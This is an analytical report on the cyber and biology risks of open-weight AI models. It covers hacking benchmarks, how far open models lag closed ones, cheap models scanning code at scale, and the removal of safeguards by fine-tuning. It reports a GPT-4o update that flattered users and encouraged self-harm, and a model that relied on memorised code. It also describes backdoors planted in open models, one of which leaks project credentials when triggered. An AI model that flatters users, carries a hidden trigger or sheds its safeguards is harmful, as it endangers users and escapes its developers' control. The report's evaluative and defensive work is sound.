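Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was even more uneven, doing much worse on hacking than its high rank on a general index would suggest. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on The Last Ones and ExploitBench and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets, from triggering a fault to running its own code on the target. In the table, the leading models' average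 ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's number of full exploits come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. An attacker who can run the model many times may care more about that one success than the average of 17 steps.

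The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to compare what the models could do. They called the assessment preliminary, partly because the way K3 was hosted limited the tests they could run.

Distillation may explain K3's profile. An American official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on a Claude model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so, as The Decoder points out, Claude's answers would teach general knowledge and programming but little about writing exploits. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into security tasks.

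The weakness didn't last long among open models as a group. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, and Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts when Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind April's jump, produced 56. On this benchmark, an open model had almost caught up in about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has raised concerns about GLM-5.3's release, arguing that its open weights make its safeguards easier to modify. Anthropic's results also aren't directly comparable with those of the two institutes, since the leading models in the institutes' test exploited almost half of the vulnerabilities.

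Barry estimates from several hacking benchmarks that GLM-5.3 is six or seven months behind the frontier, a longer lag. Counting back from August 2026, that matches it with the frontier models of January or February, well before Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 may be unusually good at the kind of exploit that ExploitBench tests.

There is also evidence that open models gain abilities in roughly the same order as closed models. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic attacks with several dependent stages. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

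In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model relied partly on code it remembered from training. An open model could therefore appear to have caught up on familiar code while remaining weaker on code it has never seen. Irregular had found the same behaviour in closed models, so the effect on the lag is hard to judge.

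None of these comparisons found an open model better at hacking than the best closed models of its time. Frontier tests are therefore a good guide to which hacking abilities open models will gain next, but they don't reliably show which of those abilities a particular open model already has.

### Preparation time

AISI calls the period before open models catch up preparation time. During it, defenders who have access to the best closed models can prepare for the day when similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The policy researcher Helen Toner has called this period an "adaptation buffer". Whether it is long enough depends on how quickly people learn of a new ability and how long they need to respond:

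$$\text{time to spare} = L - D - R$$

- $L$ is the lag between the closed model's release and the first open model with the same ability.
- $D$ is the delay between the closed model's release and the first reliable test results.
- $R$ is the time defenders need to act on those results.

Suppose the lag is five months and evaluators report after one month. A defence that takes three months would be ready a month early, but one that takes six months would be two months late. Testing closed models before their release helps because the reporting delay, $D$, can then be zero or negative.

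Governments seem to notice the warnings. AISI says that the jumps in April led to international calls for action, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. This suggests that officials pass the warnings on, but it doesn't show how many organisations followed the advice.

Defenders also need access to the closed models during this period. Hugging Face lacked that access when OpenAI's agents attacked it. An organisation in that position may have little chance to prepare before open models catch up.

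Users can remain exposed even when developers fix a flaw quickly. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the updates containing them reach users, and attackers can study a fix to find the weakness it repairs. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attack required only one click from the user. Defenders therefore have to deliver updates faster as well as write them faster.

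The time needed varies even more by kind of harm. A browser company can fix a flaw in days or weeks, but developing a vaccine or requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA usually takes much longer than the lag. If GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind the frontier on biology tasks, as The Next Web reported, early warning about biology is useful mainly as a reason to start such projects well before any model reaches the threshold.

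The lag can also shrink suddenly, because it depends on companies' release decisions as well as on technical progress. If a leading company published the weights of its best model, there would be no time to prepare. Kimi K3 came fairly close to the frontier in general ability. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI released their assessment on 23 July, which gave four days' warning before that deadline.

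Frontier tests give no warning about harms they don't measure. If evaluators never set a threshold for fraud, they won't record when closed models became good enough for it. Without that date, nobody can use the lag between closed and open models to estimate when open models will be good enough too.

For the harms that frontier tests cover, evaluators can check the forecast by giving open models the tasks they have already built for closed ones. Ten runs of V4-Pro on AISI's network would cost about $12 at the advertised price, compared with about $850 for Opus 4.5. Staff time would cost far more, but with runs this cheap, it is hard to argue that testing inexpensive open models costs too much for results that would mostly repeat what is known. V4-Pro's results on the network also differed from what its score on the narrow tasks suggested.

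## Cheap models used in quantity and inside larger systems

Capability tests usually give a model a few attempts at each task and a fairly simple scaffold. Someone using a cheap model can run it thousands of times, split the work into small steps and check the answers with other software, so these tests may understate what the model can do in practice. The best-documented example is finding security flaws in software, partly because several companies sell systems that do this and publish their results.

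### AISLE's test on isolated code

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and restricted access to the model. AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding and fixing such flaws, responded by testing much cheaper models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, reports that the company gave eight models the function containing one of Anthropic's main examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight flagged the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

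Fort describes the models as small, cheap and open, but DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is closed. He concludes that a company's advantage in this work comes from the system around the model, and AISLE sells such a system.

The main objection is that AISLE had already done the searching. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 files, and AISLE gave the models one function from one of them and explained where its input came from. Fort accepts that the same models would do no better in an autonomous scan. The models also did much worse on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, even though the prompt included a hint about the cause. Only gpt-oss-120b explained the flaw fully, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

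A test that contains only flawed code can't distinguish a model that detects flaws from one that labels all code flawed. Two days after AISLE published its results, a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. AISLE then tested most of the models on the repaired code, three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b classified it as safe every time, while gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 raised a false alarm every time.

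Describing a flaw is also much easier than exploiting it. AISLE asked the models how serious the flaw was and how someone might exploit it, but gave them no tools and didn't check whether their ideas would work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's results from a test that required working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, which had found those flaws, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

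### Searching whole files and codebases

Later that month, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested models under more realistic conditions. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compares three frontier models with two that it classes as open source. Semgrep gave each model a plain request to find the vulnerability, eight times with the whole file and eight times with only the relevant function. The table counts the runs in which the model's main finding was the FreeBSD flaw.

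| Model | Whole file, out of 8 | Function alone, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 3 |

Isolating the code therefore made a very large difference for both expensive and cheap models. With the whole file, Qwen 3.6 Plus did best on the OpenBSD flaw, mentioning the right function in all eight runs, though only once as its main finding. Opus 4.6 missed it every time. Semgrep's test doesn't directly replicate AISLE's, because it used a different prompt and the two tests had only one model in common, DeepSeek R1.

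Anthropic also narrowed the search. According to Carlini and colleagues, its scaffold had the model rank files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then assigned each run a different file. The model could also run the software to check suspected bugs. Vidoc Security, another vendor, gave GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 code in chunks and concluded that public models already had the abilities Anthropic described. Both models had mostly failed when Semgrep gave them whole files, which suggests that the workflow mattered, although Vidoc also has a commercial interest in the result.

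AISLE's follow-up dealt with the first two objections more directly. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a simple scanner that takes every file in a codebase in turn. A cheap model writes a short briefing on the file, a second request looks for flaws, and several rounds of sceptical review try to reject each finding. During the review the model can search the rest of the code. AISLE first tested the scanner on the whole FreeBSD file, 1,653 lines long, before and after the repair. For three of the models, the results can be set beside those from the isolated function:

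| Model | Found the flaw in the function | Found it in the whole file | Passed the repaired function | Passed the repaired file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The smallest model went from always raising a false alarm to never raising one, but it then missed the flaw once. With three runs each, the smaller differences mean little. AISLE also seems to have counted only alarms about this particular flaw, so a model could be marked correct on the repaired file even if it reported other problems that didn't exist.

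AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. It used GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model and the cheapest OpenAI then offered. Hundreds of findings survived the automated review. AISLE's staff examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and reported several unfixed bugs. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them, and its security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. All the model calls, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost under $100.

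This is good evidence that a cheap model can find real flaws without being told where to look. Fort doesn't claim that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, and he expects it to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's commercial system found in the encryption library OpenSSL. No one knows how many of the hundreds of unexamined findings were real.

False alarms matter much more when a model scans a whole codebase. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a model flags 90% of the flawed files and 5% of the sound ones. It would produce 45 true findings and about 1,750 false ones, or about 39 false alarms for each true finding. If an automated review then rejected 95% of the false alarms and 20% of the true findings, 36 true findings and about 87 false ones would remain. The review would make the list short enough for a small team to check, without any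 change to the model.

### What repetition adds

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated attempts help on a larger set of flaws. The researchers, all from AISLE, ran ten cheap models four times each on files containing 95 public flaws that AISLE's systems had discovered. On average, four passes found about 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one pass. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, found the most flaws, with 65, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62.

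That gain is much smaller than it would be if the passes were independent and every flaw were equally hard to find. Under those conditions, a scanner that found 45 of the 95 flaws in one pass would find about 88 in four. In practice, a model finds some flaws in almost every pass and others in almost none, so another pass often returns flaws it has already found. In the better of the two set-ups, all ten models missed the same 11 flaws in all four passes.

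Using different models helps find more flaws. In AISLE's test, twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of Luna found 65 for $128. But AISLE chose the flaws, designed the scanner and told the models which files to examine. Another AI model judged the answers, and no person audited its verdicts.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) found a larger benefit from repetition on a narrower job, checking a prepared list of possible flaws in an image-processing library. One run of the small model GPT-5 mini covered 72% to 78% of what each of three stronger models reported, and ten runs covered 97% to 99%. A GPT-5 mini run cost $161 on average, while one run of Luna, one of the stronger models, cost $71, so ten GPT-5 mini runs cost more than 20 times as much as one Luna run. The researchers did not run the software to confirm the findings, so some of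 the shared reports may be wrong.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) provides the most useful comparison from outside these companies. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and software through the same scanning pipeline, twice each, on code from a real product whose flaws were not yet public. Reviewers confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. The table gives a few of the results.

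| Model | Flaws found per run | False or unresolved reports | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | 58 | 30.1% | $0.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

Gemma, the closest of these to a low-end model, found flaws for about a cent each but missed most of them. GLM-5.3 found the most, but only 160 of the 265 in its two runs combined, and 38 flaws were each found by only one model.

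Galea Curmi and Wilde also varied the help that four of the models received. With a minimal prompt, Gemma found 13 flaws per run. A detailed prompt and a map of how the program's parts connect raised that to 25.5. The same help raised GLM-5.1 from 30.5 to 42 and left GPT-5.5 unchanged at 80. A test that gives models little help would therefore understate the weaker models' abilities most, although Gemma remained far behind even with help. These figures are averages of two runs, and a model's result could shift by a third between runs.

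### Cost per success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give a formula that combines a model's price with its success rate. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for a success is $1/p$, so

$$\text{expected cost of a success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

In the product for expected harm, $c$ stood for a probability, but here it is the cost of one attempt, and $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds. When $p$ is zero, no number of attempts will produce a success, so the cost of a success is infinite.

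AISI priced DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 at $12.50, based on tasks that both models always solved. The example below therefore combines those prices with invented success rates and checking costs. In it, each false alarm costs $50 of a specialist's time, and DeepSeek V4-Pro raises five false alarms for every true find.

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.28 | $12.50 |
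| Chance of success | 20% | 90% |
| Model cost per success | $1.40 | $13.90 |
| False alarms per true find | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of checking them | $250 | $50 |
| Total cost per success | $251.40 | $63.90 |

The cheap model is about ten times cheaper per success on model costs alone, but about four times more expensive once someone has to check the false alarms. The two models break even when checking a false alarm costs about $3.12, so which one is cheaper depends more on who or what does the checking than on model prices.

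Software can check some kinds of suspected flaw at almost no cost. A memory error usually makes a program crash under a suitable testing tool, and Carlini and colleagues say this check let through no false alarms in their work on the video library FFmpeg. A flaw that lets users see records they shouldn't doesn't crash anything, so a person often has to read the code. Even Anthropic, with a very strong model, ran short of people to check its findings. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws by late May 2026, and outside firms had reviewed 1,900, of which about 91% were real.

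The formula also has to include failed attempts. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost Anthropic under $50, but Carlini and colleagues caution that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, which works out to a few hundred dollars per finding.

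When the automatic check on a weak model's answers is imperfect, repeated attempts can improve its accuracy only so far. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied weak models that keep answering programming questions until an answer passes a set of tests. If the tests accept every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, a model that is right 2% of the time will have only about 29% of its accepted answers right, however many attempts it makes. For a model that is right half the time, the figure is about 95%. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the harm from wrong answers that passed outweighed the benefit of further attempts.

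### Testing at a fixed budget

Most tests give every model the same number of attempts or tokens. At the prices above, $12.50 buys one attempt from the expensive model or 44 from the cheap one. If the cheap model had a 5% chance of success on each attempt at a harder task, it would have a 23% chance of passing a test that allowed five independent attempts, and about a 90% chance with 44. If the expensive model succeeded 90% of the time, the two would be about equally useful to someone with $12.50 to spend on a task where software can recognise success.

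In practice, results depend heavily on which resource the evaluator holds equal. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave each model the same number of tokens. The best closed model found 116 distinct bugs for about $4,300, while the open models found between 13 and 19 each. DeepSeek's model found 19 at $11 per bug, compared with about $37 per bug for the best closed model. The $4,300 would pay for about 20 DeepSeek runs, but they would probably not find 20 times as many bugs, because repeated passes overlapped in HoF-Bench.

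Limiting the length of a run can also hide differences between models. *CTI-REALM*, a benchmark of defensive work that includes writing rules for detecting attacks, normally stops models after 70 messages. At that limit, *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) could not distinguish the leading open models from the leading closed ones. With more turns, the open model GLM-5.3 Flash scored 0.74 at $2 a run, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50.

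However, larger budgets don't always favour cheap models. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), which uses long and difficult security tasks, open models cost the least per attempt but the most per success. They solved fewer than 4% of the tasks, and GLM-5 cost more than $450 for each task it solved in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The open models usually stopped well before the 90-minute limit, so a longer limit alone would not have helped much. Fixed-budget results can also go out of date quickly. In CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (August 2026), the head of AI at the security company XBOW says that giving cheap models more time had not worked six months earlier, because they got lost on long tasks.

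A success rate at a fixed budget is still misleading if the evaluator doesn't count false alarms. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) includes repaired codebases and reports how often each model correctly calls them clean, which would have exposed the problem in AISLE's first test. Frontier models need this check too. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that they wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of sound code, though the paper argues for specialised models and its own model performed best. Evaluators also need to say whose time they have counted. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) caps spending on each run and counts any run over the cap as a failure, but its totals leave out the time analysts spend reviewing the results. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes comparing the cost of the whole process at a fixed standard of quality,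 which would include the analysts' time.

The scaffold can affect a score more than the choice of model does. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), the share of known access-control flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds. Mythos found 13.9% of the flaws, fewer than the open GLM-5.2, which found 16.0% at $4.29 a run. But Mythos was available only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep scored it by a different method, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the model. Semgrep also tested a scaffold that it sells and acknowledges an interest in that product doing well.

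An evaluator testing a cheap model for dangerous capabilities would therefore need to report the success rate and the number of false alarms at several levels of spending, as well as the scaffold, including any code or hints that a person supplied. Testing at several levels shows whether success is still rising or has levelled off. A model that goes from 5% to 40% as spending grows could become dangerous in the hands of someone with more money. A model still at zero after thousands of varied attempts probably lacks something that repetition can't supply. These results apply only to the scaffolds the evaluator tried.

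## Risks that come from copying and modifying weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can modify the model and share the modified copy. A developer's tests cover one version at one date, so they may be a poor guide to the copies people are running a year later. This applies to weak open models as well as strong ones, although the possible harm depends heavily on the original model's capabilities.

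### What a developer gives up

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. The company can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Hugging Face could take the files down, but existing copies would keep working.

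A test of biology or hacking would not have caught the fault in GPT-4o. The ability to reverse a release matters most for problems that nobody tested for, and a developer gives it up by publishing the weights.

The harm a flaw causes depends on how long people keep using the model. Suppose a flaw leads to 10 harmful incidents a month. If a company fixes its closed model after two months, the total is 20 incidents. If people keep using an open model with the same flaw, and its use halves every six months as better models appear, the total is $10 \times 6 / \ln 2$, or about 87. The harm from a permanent release is limited because most people eventually move to newer models, although someone who wants the flaw has no reason to move.

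The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A company that hosts a model can look for patterns of abuse, ban accounts and trace an incident to a customer. Tse and colleagues note that the company can also add hidden marks to generated text and images, but that someone running their own copy can leave out or remove these marks.

People can remove an open model's safeguards too. Filters that run alongside the model are trivial to switch off. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo them in any model. Developers can therefore only hope to make them harder to remove.

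Most users never have to modify a model's weights themselves. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download. An evaluator who assumes that novices can rely only on their own skills may badly underestimate the capabilities they can get.

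Closed models also carry these risks. Tse and colleagues point out that customers have overridden safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell, and a thief who copied a closed model's weights could pass them on as freely as open weights. But the company can at least try to protect its fine-tuning service and its weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* details the test in which OpenAI staff acted as attackers against gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a copy whose refusals have been removed.

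OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. For biology, they trained the model further on specialist questions and web browsing, with extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it trailed experts most. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, with access to a command line and the web.

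They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level in both fields. If the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High as well.

| Biology test | What it covers | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
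|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Faults in protocols that are not available online | Lower | Clearly higher |

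SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

On the written test, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the model scored above the expert level of about 20%. It still scored below the expert mark of 54% on ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in protocols.

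The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Web browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

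The researchers tried several other ways to raise the hacking scores, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional exercises. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system the attempts would probably attract attention.

OpenAI accepted that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of open models, and the results of its study contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The study was a serious attempt to measure what an attacker could do. The researchers had better tools than most attackers have, but they were assessing their own company's product.

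They also acknowledged that they might have missed some of the model's potential. Their training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and they did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so those models were probably more dangerous than their scores suggested. The existing danger from open models was therefore probably greater than the comparison implies, and gpt-oss probably added even less to it.

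The study is less encouraging about filtering training data, one of the few safeguards that might survive copying. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Other researchers have had better results. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. They describe one method that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training but discarded many harmless documents. A filtered model can still use dangerous information given in a prompt.

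Open models have improved a lot since August 2025. Kimi K3 has completed AISI's simulated network attack once, whereas no model in OpenAI's study could finish even a small network without hints. The networks were different, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss therefore can't be assumed to apply to later open models, and RAND's review suggests that few of those have had an equally demanding test. OpenAI's researchers warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level.

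### Why removing safeguards matters more in large models

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the smallest models are not the main danger. Researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards.

A model's score is its accuracy on WMDP's questions about weapons-related knowledge, multiplied by how often it complies with openly dangerous requests. This is close to the product $c \times f$ for expected harm. The "safety gap" is how much the score rises when someone removes the model's safeguards.

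The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. Without safeguards, compliance was as high as 95%, while accuracy on WMDP hardly changed. The safety training had taught the models to withhold dangerous knowledge but had not removed it.

With safeguards in place, the combined score stayed below 0.05 for most Llama models, whatever their size, because the larger models had more knowledge but also refused more reliably. When the safeguards were removed, the score rose with model size. An evaluator who tested only the safeguarded versions could have mistakenly concluded that the smallest and largest models were about equally safe.

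The raw accuracy figures understate the difference because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The second and third rows below correct for this, assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, and that knowing one fact is independent of knowing another.

| | Llama with 1 billion parameters | Llama with 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct biology answers | About 55% | About 85% |
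| Answers it knows | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that it knows five required facts | 1% | 33% |

For a task that needs all five facts, people would have to make about 32 times as many attempts with the small model to do as much harm. More people can run a small model at home, which narrows the difference, but they can also pay a hosting company to run a large open one.

Removing safeguards can also make small models less useful. Dombrowski and colleagues tested two techniques for doing this. One lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The other left quality almost unchanged.

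The study covered only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering. WMDP questions are also themselves harmless, so a model that answers them correctly may still give poor answers to dangerous ones. Still, one would expect this trend for weapons, because a mistake at any of several steps can ruin the attempt. The trend may not hold for harms that even a very small model can already help cause.

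### How small increases add up

A developer that publishes a model a little stronger than existing ones can fairly say the model adds little risk. If every developer does this in turn, the total risk can still become dangerously high.

Suppose evaluators set a danger threshold at a capability score of 50, and the best open model scores 40. A rule allows any release that raises the best open score by no more than 3 points. Six developers then release models in turn, each raising the best score by 2 points. Every release complies with the rule, but the fifth reaches the threshold at 50 and the sixth exceeds it at 52. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so the baseline for the next comparison never falls.

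The rule limits marginal risk but not absolute risk, the total danger once a model is released. OpenAI's researchers gave marginal risk extra weight for gpt-oss because they would have no good way to intervene after release. They also warned that a series of open models could reach high or critical capability without any single large jump.

An absolute limit would stop the fifth release, but it can be too strict in other cases. If someone has already published a model that scores 52, blocking one that scores 51 prevents very little harm, unless the new model is much cheaper or easier to run. A sensible rule would therefore depend on both how much a release adds and the resulting total. Equal score increases may also add unequal risk. Going from 48 to 50 could matter far more than going from 40 to 42 if it lets a model complete the step that had been stopping attackers.

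It isn't clear who should track the total, since the six releases could come from six companies in different countries. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. But if a developer holds back its model after such a review, a competitor may publish a similar one the next month, so a government institute may be better placed to track the total.

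### Whether open models need a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues conclude that open models should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability, for two main reasons. A skilled team can get more out of the weights than the released version shows, and once the weights are public, no hosted service can block requests or ban users. They recommend weighing the model's ability, where people will use it, who might misuse it and how well society could absorb the harm, rather than lowering the threshold by a fixed amount.

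Suppose society will tolerate 10 assisted attempts in every 1,000. If the closed model's safeguards fail 2% of the time, as in the earlier comparison, the model can have at most a 50% chance of helping with an attempt that gets past them, while an open model without safeguards can have at most a 1% chance of helping with any attempt.

What this means for a test score depends on how steeply the chance of helping rises with ability. On the curve from item response theory, a model can help half the time when its ability equals the difficulty $b$. It can help 1% of the time when its ability is

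$$\theta = b - \frac{\ln 99}{a} \approx b - \frac{4.6}{a}$$

where $a$ is the steepness of the curve. If $a$ is 2, the threshold for the open model should be 2.3 units lower than for the closed one. If $a$ is 10, it should be only about 0.5 units lower. When a harm depends on one difficult step that models either can or can't solve, the two thresholds are close together. When every improvement helps a little, they are far apart. A single reduction for every kind of harm would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

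Whether an open model needs a lower threshold than a closed one depends on what the closed model's threshold means. If it marks the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without safeguards, an open model can use the same threshold, as long as evaluators test it after a serious attempt to modify it. OpenAI did this when it held the modified gpt-oss to its usual High threshold. Lowering the threshold as well would count the missing safeguards twice. If the closed model's threshold assumes working safeguards, or if evaluators test the open model only as released, Tse and colleagues are right that the open model's threshold should be lower.

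There is still a case for some extra margin, because attackers will have better tools next year and can use them on weights published today. The evaluators may also have missed something that a determined team will find.

A lower threshold also delays models that researchers and defenders could use. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that open release can strengthen society's defences, and that outside scrutiny might justify raising the threshold over time. They apply their argument only to misuse and accidents. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

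Z.AI co-wrote the framework and publishes open models, so it is recommending a stricter standard for its own products, which makes the recommendation somewhat more credible. But the framework gives no figure for the reduction, so a developer that wants to release a model can easily decide that the model falls below the threshold.

### Compressed, merged and tampered copies

Many people who modify a model mean no harm. They compress it by storing its parameters less precisely to fit it on a smaller computer, merge it with another model to combine their strengths, or fine-tune it for a particular job. In joint guidance from October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA warned that any of these changes can weaken a model's safeguards without affecting how well it does its tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

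A frontier benchmark would not reveal this kind of change, because the copy would score about as well as the original. This is a particular problem for low-end models, because someone who runs a model on a laptop is probably using a compressed copy, which a stranger may have prepared. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company could therefore make a well-behaved small model more likely to help with fraud just by training it to answer customers' questions.

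Others alter copies deliberately. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that only a particular trigger activates, in a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. The company used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool, the trigger caused it to leak the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe used a different method to plant a backdoor, changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

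In these cases the danger comes from the access people give the model. A model that can read the project's passwords needs very little skill to leak them, so a low score on hacking doesn't mean the passwords are safe.

More testing may also fail to find a trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, an evaluator who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature can confirm that a file matches what the developer published, and they tell companies to record any unsigned model as an unresolved risk.

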